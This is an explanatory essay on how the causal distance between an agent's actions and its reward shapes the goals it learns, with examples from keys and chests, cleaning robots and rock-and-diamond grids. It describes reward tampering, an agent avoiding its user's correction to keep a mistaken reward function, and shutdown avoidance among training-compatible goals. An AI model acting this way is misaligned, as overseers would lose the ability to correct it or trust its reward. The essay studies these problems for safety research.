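# How causal distance between an agent's actions and its reward shapes the goals it learns

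## The path from action to reward, and the goals that can form along it

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment. A scoring procedure turns the results into numbers, called rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it does more of whatever preceded high rewards. Rewards seldom follow directly from actions. For example, a cleaning robot moves its arm, the arm moves a brush, the floor becomes clean, a camera registers the clean floor, and software records a score. A robot that does well in training may have learned to pursue the clean floor, as its designers presumably intended. But it may instead have learned to pursue the brush's motion or the score, because all three occurred together in training.

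The result can be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a situation unlike those of its training but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that it may be more dangerous than plain incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad states. Their agents pursued the wrong goals even though the reward was correct. If the chain of causes and effects between action and reward contains several things an agent could pursue, the chain's length and make-up might affect which of them the agent ends up pursuing.

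### The game of keys and chests

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a small game that illustrates the problem. The agent moves tile by tile through a maze in which some tiles hold keys and others hold chests. Stepping onto a key adds it to an inventory of unlimited size. Stepping onto a chest while holding any key opens the chest and uses up both the chest and the key. Stepping onto a chest without a key does nothing. The game gives a reward each time a chest opens and at no other time.

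During training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so an agent that goes from key to key will run into enough chests on the way to score well. In the version that Langosco and colleagues built, training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes reversed that ratio.

A few standard terms describe how an agent learns such a game. The state is the situation at one moment: the layout, the agent's position, the keys it holds. The policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each available move in each state. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable parameters. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, and the return is the total reward from an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating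 Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the expected return of a policy π under a reward function R, for a given layout, as

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E denotes an average over everything left to chance. With γ = 0.99, a chest that opens at step 20 adds about 0.82 times as much as one that opens at step 0.

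Training alternates between having the agent play many episodes and changing its parameters so that moves that led to better returns than expected become more probable. The training algorithm receives numbers, and nothing in the update refers to chests, so the update does not determine whether the resulting policy is "about" chests, keys or something else.

### Drawing the path

A causal graph shows which variables influence which others. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B while the other variables stay fixed. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a garden sprinkler in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*. The sprinkler is on with probability 30%. The grass is certain to turn green if the sprinkler is on, and turns green with probability 30% if it is off. Someone who sees green grass should raise their estimate of the probability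 that the sprinkler was on from 30% to about 59%. Someone who paints the grass green learns nothing about the sprinkler, so their estimate should stay at 30%. Setting a variable from outside, as the painter does, is called an intervention, and interventions distinguish causes from mere correlates.

For keys and chests, the causal path from an action to its reward looks like this:

move → key held → chest opened → reward recorded → policy updated

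Nodes closer to the action are upstream, and nodes further from it are downstream. The last node affects the agent's actions in later episodes. Because this kind of causal graph has no loops, those later actions are new nodes further downstream.

The drawing simplifies the step from key to chest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows how to write each node as an equation in its direct causes. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the middle of the path becomes: chest opened = key held × standing on a chest. The agent needs to walk to a chest as well as hold a key, so its own later moves are part of the link between key and chest.

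An action can also affect reward through more than one path, so there may be no single distance between them. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a graph for a system that recommends posts to a user and aims for clicks. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, and it also affects the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. The designers object only to the longer path, because it works by manipulating the user.

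An agent could in principle learn to pursue any node on the path. At the upstream end, it might only tend to keep moving through unvisited corridors. It might pursue keys, or it might pursue open chests, which is the intended goal (the one its designers want it to have). It might also pursue a rising reward count by whatever means are available, or even a particular kind of policy update, such as one that leaves its current policy intact.

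Some node names could describe more than one goal. An agent with a "key" goal, for example, might value having a large stock of keys or value picking them up. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that valued a large stock would have reason to avoid chests, and training would penalise it heavily. An agent that valued picking up keys would be indifferent to chests and could do quite well. Of the two goals, only the second is a plausible result of training.

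Some candidate goals target things that are not on the causal path to reward. In Langosco and colleagues' version, the screen displays the keys in the inventory. Holding a key makes its icon appear, but the icon has no further effect. Erasing the icon would not stop the chests from opening, but removing the key would. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case, a hypothetical agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes, though redness has no influence on the reward.

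Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a proxy goal as a reward function that calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but very different behaviour in some others. A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the intended goal.

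The red-door proxy fits this definition because no training maze distinguishes it from the intended goal. Keys fit less well, since a policy that collects every key and avoids every chest is optimal for key collection but earns no reward, so the training mazes do strictly distinguish the two goals. Keys still work as a proxy because chests are hard to avoid when there are so many of them. Langosco and colleagues accordingly describe their agents' learned strategy as collecting keys while sometimes visiting chests.

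### Three senses of distance

"Far from the reward" can mean at least three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Causal distance here means the number of nodes between action and reward. On the path above, two nodes separate a move from the recorded reward. This number depends on which variables the graph includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one variable is a direct cause of another only relative to a chosen set of variables, and a more detailed graph can always add variables between them. Between "chest opened" and "reward recorded", one could insert the game setting a flag, a function reading the flag, and a line of code storing a number. The claim that goals tend to form two nodes from the reward is therefore meaningless until someone specifies the graph. Comparisons of distance are more reliable when the experimenter changes the task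 itself, say by adding a lever that the agent must pull to release each key, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

Time delay is different from the number of nodes on the path. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL* (2023) measures it with the credit assignment length. At a given point in play, this is the smallest number of steps over which the best action yields strictly more total reward than any alternative. For a whole policy, it is the largest such number over all the histories the policy visits. If a key lies twelve moves from the nearest chest, stepping onto the key doesn't change the total reward until the agent reaches the chest, so the credit assignment length there is at least twelve. Delay and node count can vary independently. Hubinger and colleagues describe a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later, which is a single arrow with a long delay. The three extra steps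 of game code in the previous paragraph add nodes but take no game time.

The reliability of each link also matters. One natural measure is how much the cause changes the probability of the effect, which in the garden is 100% minus 30%, or 0.7. For a chain of yes-or-no variables in which each depends only on the one before, these differences multiply. Four links of 0.9 give about 0.66 overall, while a single link of 0.5 gives 0.5, so a long path can be more reliable than a short one. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a measure with a similar purpose, the counterfactual advantage, which splits an action's influence on return into what the action itself contributes and what is due to luck. Luck here includes chance events, noise in the reward, and the agent's own future actions. So when an agent picks up a key, whether the key ever reaches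 a chest counts as partly luck.

Keys and chests shows why it is useful to separate the number of steps on the path from their reliability. Switching from the training mazes to the test mazes adds no steps, so if an agent goes wrong in the test, it isn't because the path got longer. The switch most directly changes reliability, since every key can open a chest in training but at most half of them can in the test.

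In practice the three quantities tend to change together. Placing the chests further from the keys lengthens the delay, lowers the discounted value of each chest, and, because episodes have a time limit, makes a key less likely to be of any use. An experiment that varies "distance" in this way changes at least two things at once, so its result does not show which one mattered.

### What it means for an agent to have a goal

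The claim that an agent has "internalised" a goal may be about its behaviour or about its internal workings, and evidence for one kind of claim may not support the other.

Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the objective its behaviour appears to optimise. More exactly, it is what inverse reinforcement learning would recover if it worked perfectly, where inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from observed actions. They point out that this definition is broad enough to give even a bottle cap a behavioural objective of a sort, which is to behave exactly as a bottle cap does.

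Langosco and colleagues use a stricter test. They calculate how probable an agent's movements would be if it were pursuing a reward function from a list of candidates, and compare that with how probable they would be if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small gridworld, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked reliably to the place where the goal had been in training. It assigned 0.07 to a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The test distinguishes an agent with the wrong goal from one that has lost competence, as intended, but it requires a sensible list of candidate goals and soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

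The internal notion concerns how the network produces its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. When training produces such a network, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. A network of reflexes ("if a key is in view, approach it") and a network that plans routes to maximise its count of keys might behave identically in every maze tried so far. They would probably differ if a new means of getting keys appeared, because only the planner would work out how to use it.

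Real networks can also fall between these descriptions. Many agents have one component that chooses actions and another, the value function, that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found a case in which the two favoured different things, so "the goal inside the network" did not refer to a single thing. Most experiments on learned goals measure only behaviour, so they support claims about behavioural goals, and any further claim is an inference.

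The states an agent pursues can differ from the measure used to train it. Textbooks commonly say that the agent's goal is to maximise reward, which is correct as a description of the training measure. But once training ends and the parameters are frozen, the agent can keep walking towards chests without any reward. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness, though humans care about food and company and seldom about the frequency of their genes.

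An agent can still pursue reward itself, since "reward recorded" is a node like the others. But concluding that a particular agent does so requires evidence about that agent beyond the fact that reward shaped it.

### Proxies upstream and downstream of the goal

A proxy's position relative to the intended goal affects how the proxy fails. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with two cleaning robots that both clean well in training.

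One robot's goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping produces the clean floors that the designers want, so this proxy is upstream of their goal. In deployment, the robot scatters the dust back onto the floor so that it can sweep again. The other robot's goal is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner. Cleaning the floor puts dust there, so this proxy is downstream of clean floors, and the robot cleans only as a means to get dust. When it comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil.

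An upstream proxy fails when the agent can get the proxy without its usual effect, or can undo the effect and start over. Keys, for example, are upstream of the open chest, and surplus keys are enough to mislead an agent that pursues them. A downstream proxy fails when the agent finds a new route to it that bypasses the intended goal. Recorded reward is downstream of the open chest, so an agent that pursues it will open chests until it finds another way to increase the recorded reward.

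The terminology is easy to confuse because Hubinger and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues use "instrumental" differently. Hubinger and colleagues call the sweeping robot "side-effect aligned", because the clean floor is a side effect of what it pursues, and the dust-collecting robot "instrumentally aligned", because it cleans as a means to its goal. Langosco and colleagues call keys "instrumental goals", because keys are useful for opening chests. A key-gathering agent therefore has an instrumental goal in Langosco and colleagues' terms but is side-effect aligned in Hubinger and colleagues' terms. The terms "upstream" and "downstream" avoid this conflict.

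It also helps to reserve "instrumental" for the way an agent holds a goal. An agent that collects keys only to open chests has keys as an instrumental goal, and it should stop once it has enough. If it collects keys for their own sake, they are a terminal goal and it will keep collecting them.

Hubinger and colleagues fit both robots into one scheme. A proxy and the training objective can rise together whenever some node X causes both. If X is the proxy itself, the proxy is upstream of the training objective, and if X is the training objective, the proxy is downstream. If X is a third thing, the proxy is on a side branch. Key icons on the screen are a proxy of this kind, because holding keys makes the icons appear and also lets the agent open chests. The scheme doesn't rank these possibilities by likelihood, so it gives no reason to expect a key-gatherer more often than a reward-seeker, or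 either more often than an agent that opens chests for their own sake.

An experiment could test whether the learned goal stays near the action, settles somewhere in the middle, or moves to the reward as distance grows. It would train agents on versions of a task that differ in the number of nodes between action and reward, with delay and reliability held as constant as possible. It would then place each agent in situations that separate neighbouring nodes: spare keys when no chests remain, chests that open but give no reward, and a reward available without a chest. The agent's choices would show where on the path its behavioural goal lies. Repeating the experiment but varying delay or reliability instead would show whether the number of nodes has any effect of its own.

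## Which steps on the path an optimising agent has reason to control

An agent that pursues open chests has a reason to collect keys, since it cannot open a chest without one, but it has no such reason to affect the key icons on the screen. Causal influence diagrams express this reasoning as a rule about graphs, which predicts how agents with goals at different points on the path will differ.

### Decisions, utilities and the paths between them

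A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for the utility it maximises. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define it as a graph with no loops and three kinds of node. Decision nodes (squares) are the agent's choices. Utility nodes (diamonds) hold numbers, have no outgoing arrows, and the agent chooses to maximise their expected sum. Chance nodes (circles) are all the other variables. An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for causal influence, as before. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's tail when it chooses.

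*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares that chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. The diagram is choice → position → utility. Going right has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left has 0.3.

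Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive to capture whether an agent has reason to control a variable X. Take an optimal policy, and suppose that X had the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else stayed as the optimal decision left it. Write U(X ← d) for the resulting utility, and o for what the agent observes before choosing. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, some decision d makes a difference:

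E[ U(X ← d) | o ] ≠ E[ U | o ]

The mouse's optimal choice is to go right. If it chose right but ended up where going left would have taken it, its expected utility would fall from 0.7 to 0.3, so it has an incentive to control its position.

Older definitions asked only whether an agent would benefit from controlling a variable if it somehow could. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would then always have an incentive to bring about its opponent's immediate resignation, even when no move could cause it. The newer definition requires that the decision affect X and that X affect utility. For diagrams with a single decision, this leads to a simple graphical condition, which both papers prove: a diagram permits a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path

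decision → … → X → … → utility

Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and who cares about test results. The decision affects attendance, which affects results, so the lecturer may have reason to control attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer's decision does not affect illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to control it.

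The restriction to one decision is milder than it sounds, because the choice of a whole policy can count as a single decision.

### What a path establishes

A control incentive requires the path, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. When the path is present, some probabilities and utilities would create an incentive, but the actual ones may not. For example, if the mouse's cheese is equally likely to be on either side, both choices yield 0.5 and the incentive disappears, although the graph is unchanged. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore say in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can establish that an instrumental goal is absent, but not that one is present.

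The condition does not depend on causal distance. A node right after the decision and a node ten steps later both qualify if they lie on a path to utility. Distance can affect the value of control, but only through the reliability of the links. The mouse gains 0.4 by choosing right over left, which is the reliability of the ice (0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5) times the reliability of the cheese's location (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8). The graph contains none of these numbers, so it cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

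Control incentives also exclude side effects, however large, such as a key-gathering agent opening chests along the way. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses the broader term "impact incentive" for an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence serves its utility or is a by-product.

Finally, the analysis depends on the graph being accurate. If the modeller overlooks an arrow, such as one for a bug that lets the player change the score, the analysis will wrongly rule out an incentive.

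### Two ways to tamper with reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues apply these diagrams to the reward process, everything that turns events in the world into the training reward, including sensors, graders and code. Reward tampering means raising reward by changing this process or its inputs instead of doing the task.

In their basic model, the state Sₜ alone determines the reward Rₜ. Over three steps, the first action A₁ can affect later rewards in two ways:

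A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃

Their running example is a grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and rocks kept out of it, so the reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. In this version, the agent can raise its reward only by moving objects.

The next version lets the agent change the reward function. The reward becomes

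Rₜ = a × (diamonds in goal area) + b × (rocks in goal area)

where a and b are parameters of the reward function and each is either +1 or −1. The intended values are a = +1 and b = −1, but the game starts with a function that mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. One tile in the grid represents the user, and stepping on it sets both parameters to their intended values. Two other tiles represent the parameters themselves, and stepping on one flips its sign.

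The diagram now needs a node Θₜ for the reward function in force at step t, and it has a new path:

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

An agent that maximises observed reward may therefore have reason to control the reward function, and in this grid it does. The optimal policy is to set both parameters to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds. Suppose the agent can move one diamond and two rocks to the goal area. It can then earn at most 2 per step under the mistaken initial function, 1 under the corrected one, and 3 under the tampered one. The state that earns 3 is worth only 1 − 2 = −1 by the designers' standard. The agent also has reason to avoid the user, since a visit would halve the reward it could get under the initial function.

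A third version leaves the reward function alone but lets the agent change what the function receives. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, as if the agent had taped a small picture to its camera lens. The most rewarding plan is to cover the view with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area. If Θᴼₜ stands for the relationship between the state and the observation Oₜ, the relevant path is

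A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call the first kind of interference reward function (RF) tampering and the second RF-input tampering. A real bug in some versions of a Super Mario game could make the first kind possible, because it lets particular sequences of moves run arbitrary code from inside the game. For the second kind, they imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and so stops driving.

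Input tampering hinders the agent if it relies on the same observations as the reward function, because pictures on the lens also hide the maze from the agent. The incentive to tamper is stronger when the agent and the reward function have separate sensors, since the agent can then give the reward function false observations and still see the maze.

A reader could not identify either kind of tampering from a description of the grid alone. The parameter tiles are ordinary tiles that change how much reward later states give. Stepping on them counts as tampering only because the designers regard those tiles as the reward function and did not intend the agent to touch them. The paths show only that tampering may be worthwhile. If the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, for instance, the agent would have no reason to change it.

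### Moving the goal along the path

The tampering results assume that the agent's utility is the observed reward. Whether that holds for a learned goal is in question, so it helps to redraw the keys-and-chests example with the utility in different places.

Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows, so "key held" cannot be one, because holding a key affects chests. It stays a chance node and gains an arrow to a new utility node. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a general method of this kind, with one value node for each variable that contributes value of its own. Variables without a value node may still matter instrumentally through their effects.

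To include tampering, suppose that the game sets a flag when a chest opens and that scoring code reads the flag and records the reward:

move → key held → chest opened → flag set → reward recorded → policy updated

Suppose too that a bug lets certain moves set the flag directly or alter the scoring code, which also has an arrow into "reward recorded". For now, assume that the agent cares only about the current episode and that the policy update comes after that episode ends. "Key held" here means the event of getting a key.

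| Utility attached to | Nodes the agent may have reason to control | Nodes it has no reason to control |
|---|---|---|
| Key held | Key held | Chest opened, flag, scoring code, reward recorded, policy updated |
| Chest opened | Key held, chest opened | Flag, scoring code, reward recorded, policy updated |
| Reward recorded | Key held, chest opened, flag, scoring code, reward recorded | Policy updated |

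Moving the utility downstream never removes a node from the middle column, because anything that can affect an earlier node on the path can also affect a later one. Only the agent that values recorded reward has any use for the bug. An agent that values open chests has no reason to alter the scoring code, even if it understands the code perfectly and is able to change it, because altering the code opens no chests.

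A midway goal can still be unsafe. The chest agent has reason to use any new way of opening chests, including ones the designers would dislike, such as smashing them. It also has no direct reason to protect the scoring code, and might damage it as a side effect.

### How a reason to tamper can return

These conclusions hold only if no path leads from the later nodes back to the agent's utility. Some games create such a path within a single episode. If a higher score extended the time limit, an agent that valued keys would have reason to raise its score, because more time would let it collect more keys.

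Training itself can create a return path, because the policy update affects later moves:

move now → reward recorded → policy updated → later moves → later chests

If an agent values chests in later episodes as well as this one, "reward recorded" and "policy updated" lie between its decision and its utility. It may have reason to influence both, even though it doesn't value reward itself.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse a similar path in the grid. They consider an agent that judges future states by its current reward function, while expecting that its later actions will follow whatever function is in force at the time. Its first action can affect its utility by this route:

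A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

where the original function determines R₃. They assume that the reward function has no direct effect on the environment, carries no information about how the environment behaves, and scores only states of the environment. Under those assumptions, the only reason such an agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. In the grid it begins with the mistaken function, stays away from the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. It gains nothing from inflating its score, but it still avoids correction. The same paper describes designs that remove this reason.

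The return path matters because the later actions may serve a different goal. Normally, if every path from a node to utility runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent has reason to influence that node only to make it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) similarly separates incentives for information from incentives for direct control. In its fitness-tracker example, the agent has reason to control the tracker's firmware to get better information, and physical activity for its direct effect. An agent that expects to keep its goal can trust its later self to choose well, given good information. If training may change the goal, the later self resembles a different agent, and influencing its goal can be worthwhile.

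An indirect reason of this kind can affect an agent's behaviour only if the agent values something that happens after the update and represents, at least implicitly, how its present behaviour affects the update. It must also value the difference the update makes more than what it gives up now. A simple maze-running network plausibly doesn't represent how its behaviour affects the update. A longer path adds more ways for the effect to weaken, but if the links are reliable, length alone does not remove the incentive.

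### Utility over acts, observations, internal states and the environment

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on agents that explicitly maximise a utility function, classifies goals differently. It draws a boundary between agent and environment and distinguishes actions, environment states, observations and the agent's internal states. An action changes the environment, which produces an observation, which changes the agent's internal state, which determines the next action. The essay then sorts agents by which of these four their utility depends on.

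Its example of an action-based agent is "twitch-bot", which values only twitching. The closest case in the maze is an agent that values moving for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser is environment-based. An observation-based agent might value seeing a high score in a video game, and an internal-based agent might value only its own happiness.

The classification groups together some steps that the keys-and-chests path separates. Keys, chests, flags and stored scores are all states of the environment, so agents that pursue any of them belong to the same class. The classification also distinguishes the reward that the computer records from the reward that the agent sees, which the path does not. In many training set-ups, the reward reaches only the learning algorithm and the agent never observes it.

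Within one pass round the cycle, the results match the redrawn diagrams. Internal states are downstream of observations, so an agent that values an internal state has reason to change it directly or to change its observations, say by building a virtual reality. An agent that values observations also has reason to build the virtual reality, but typically has no reason to alter its internal state. People often call both behaviours "wireheading", after experiments with electrodes in the brain. The essay argues that the word confuses matters, since each agent is maximising what it values. Designers still have good reason to distinguish the two behaviours, because different safeguards would stop each one.

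The essay also warns that an agent's behaviour usually doesn't reveal its type. Its example is Alice, who cares about the real world and refuses to enter a perfect simulation. One could also describe her as caring only about her observations and finding the observation of entering a simulation extremely unpleasant. This description is more complicated, but it fits everything Alice does. One exception is an environment that consists of a single switch. If an optimal agent flips the switch at every step, the agent's utility cannot depend on the switch's position alone. In less artificial settings, the essay relies on a preference for simpler descriptions.

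### Finding the goal by guaranteeing outcomes

A more precise test is to change the situation and see whether the agent changes its plan. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) bases a definition of intention on this test. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still have a reason to start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

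The full definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′. The agent intends a set of outcomes if they belong to some set Y for which

E[ U under π ] ≤ E[ U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π ]

and no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. Using a set allows for an agent that acts for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. The definition also fixes outcomes only in the circumstances where doing so matters. If a chest happens to spring open by itself, the agent did not intend that opening, even if it values open chests.

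The steps an agent must take to reach its goal count as intended. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and must first obtain beans, work the machine and avoid being switched off. The robot intends each of these steps because it could skip any step that someone guaranteed. They call such a step an "instrumental goal". They also prove that intention has the same graphical condition as a control incentive, namely a path from the decision through the outcome to utility.

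The definition suggests a test for keys and chests. An experimenter fixes one node at a time at the value the agent's usual behaviour would produce, and tells the agent. If its keys are guaranteed, all three agents in the table should stop collecting keys. If the chests are guaranteed to open and score as usual, the chest agent and the reward agent should stop working for them, while the key agent continues to collect keys. If the score is guaranteed but the chests are not, only the reward agent should stop. The best estimate of an agent's goal is therefore the furthest downstream node that changes its behaviour when guaranteed. One test is not enough, because an agent that stops collecting keys once they are guaranteed might have wanted them either as a means or for their own sake.

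Ward and colleagues prove that behaviour reveals intention in this way if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and changes its policy only when the change brings strictly more utility. Real systems meet these assumptions approximately at best. In one demonstration, the researchers told GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to make a user say "banana". They also told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". The definition predicts this behaviour for a two-step path, though the researchers had specified the goal themselves.

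The test can mislead because an intervention meant to fix one outcome can also change the agent's beliefs or goals. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

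Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A frozen reinforcement-learning policy generally does not meet this definition, because it cannot adapt after training, but the training process that produced it does. A network that keeps collecting keys after the chests have opened may simply have no response to open chests. Retraining it under each intervention would remove this problem, but would not show what the original network pursued. It would only show that the training process optimises recorded reward, which the designers already knew.

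Other methods score the fit between behaviour and a goal without requiring such interventions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better an agent's choices can be predicted by assuming it optimises a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a mouse that can see which of two directions leads to cheese, the score is 0.69 if it always goes towards the cheese and 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time. The score is zero for any utility function that the agent's decisions cannot affect. But where keys reliably lead to chests and chests to reward, all three would probably get about the same score as goals.

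Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. One of their reasons is that observers struggle to tell a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a slightly more specific one, such as winning it within a certain time. This is a serious problem for any claim to have found an agent's one true goal. It is less serious when locating the goal on a given graph, because the experimenter has listed the candidates and can choose situations that distinguish them. The answer then depends on the graph, as causal distance does.

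Knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to predict its behaviour, which also depends on its beliefs about the world. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider a medical system that correctly predicts the effects of two treatments in its training environment, and ask which it would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. They construct two internal models of the world that agree on all the training data but favour opposite treatments for the new patients. The treatments score 0.8 and 0.2 in one model, and 0.4 and 0.8 in the other. An unexpected choice in a test maze may therefore reflect a mistaken belief about how keys and chests work, even in an agent that pursues exactly what its designers intended.

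### The goal is an assumption of the diagram

All of these diagrams take the utility node as given. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore calls incentive analysis descriptive, meaning that it shows what an agent has an incentive to do in a given causal graph. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues likewise say that their work on tampering concerns only outer alignment, which is whether the training objective is the right one. They distinguish this from inner alignment, which is whether a learned model that is itself an optimiser pursues that objective.

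The result that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have reason to tamper therefore applies to agents that maximise observed reward, and a trained network does not necessarily do that. The three keys-and-chests diagrams differ only in where the modeller attaches the utility, so we cannot tell from them which of the three agents training would produce.

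## Why reward data cannot tell neighbouring steps apart

Suppose the code for keys and chests sets its flag whenever a chest opens and at no other time. In training, an agent that values open chests and an agent that values set flags would make the same moves and earn the same reward. More training of the same kind would not reveal which goal an agent has, because every new episode would fit both goals equally well.

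### The goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set. A reward function belongs to this set if, in every state the agent visited during training, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward according to that function. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always at the far end of the training levels, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end".

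The definition depends on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. Suppose a goal values picking up a key at 2 and opening a chest at −1. Doing both is worth 1, but taking the key and leaving the chest shut is worth 2. The training mazes allow this, so the goal is incompatible with a policy that opens chests. But in training the agent can't open a chest without setting its flag, or set the flag without opening the chest. A goal that values set flags at 2 and open chests at −1 is therefore training-compatible.

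A short calculation gives the effect of adding nodes. Suppose that k nodes always occur together, whatever the agent does in training, and that a goal gives weight wᵢ to node i. If each node occurs x times in an episode, the episode is worth

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) × x

Any weights on the nodes that add up to 1 reproduce the reward exactly. With one node, only one goal fits. With two nodes, the possible weights form a line, with three (chest opened, flag set, reward recorded) they form a plane, and each further node adds a dimension.

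A larger set of goals does not in itself make the intended goal less likely. Describing the scoring code in finer detail adds nodes, and therefore goals, without changing the training. The size of the set would determine probabilities only if training picked a goal from it at random.

Krakovna and Kramar do assume, as a simplification, that training picks at random among the goals that fit the training data, and they use this to prove a result about shutdown. Their agent enters a new state where it can shut down, which leads to a final state that it visits only once. It could instead reach any of n other states and keep returning to them. If shutting down is best under a goal that fits the training data, swapping the final state's reward with that of any one of the n states produces a goal under which shutting down is no longer best, provided the agent discounts the future only slightly.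 The new goal still fits the training data, since the agent never visited these states in training. So for every goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour avoiding it. With n = 9, at least 90% of the goals that fit the data favour avoiding shutdown. Real training methods are more likely to produce some goals than others, so the 90% doesn't predict how often real agents would avoid shutdown, but the proof does show how little training rewards constrain an agent in states it has never visited.

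### Breaking the path on either side of the intended goal

Reward can separate two nodes only in a situation where one occurs without the other. It matters which link fails.

In an episode with spare keys and no chests, the agent can pick up keys, but nothing after "key held" happens and the game records no reward. The missing reward is evidence against every goal upstream of the chest at once.

Suppose a fault stops the flag from being set when a chest opens. The agent opens the chest and again receives no reward. This time the evidence counts against open chests, the intended goal, and in favour of the flag or the recorded reward. If the designers noticed the fault and entered the missing reward by hand, that would count against the flag, but "reward recorded" would still fit, because the training data consist of recorded rewards.

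Designers can rule out nodes upstream of the intended goal by including episodes in which the link from those nodes to the goal fails. They can rule out some downstream nodes by correcting the reward, but they cannot use reward to rule out the recording of reward itself.

### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses this asymmetry in an argument about an idealised advanced agent that learns about its goal from its observations. If the agent's designers send it a large reward to indicate that they like something about the world, it may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) reviewed similar arguments about AIXI, a theoretical model of a general reinforcement learner.

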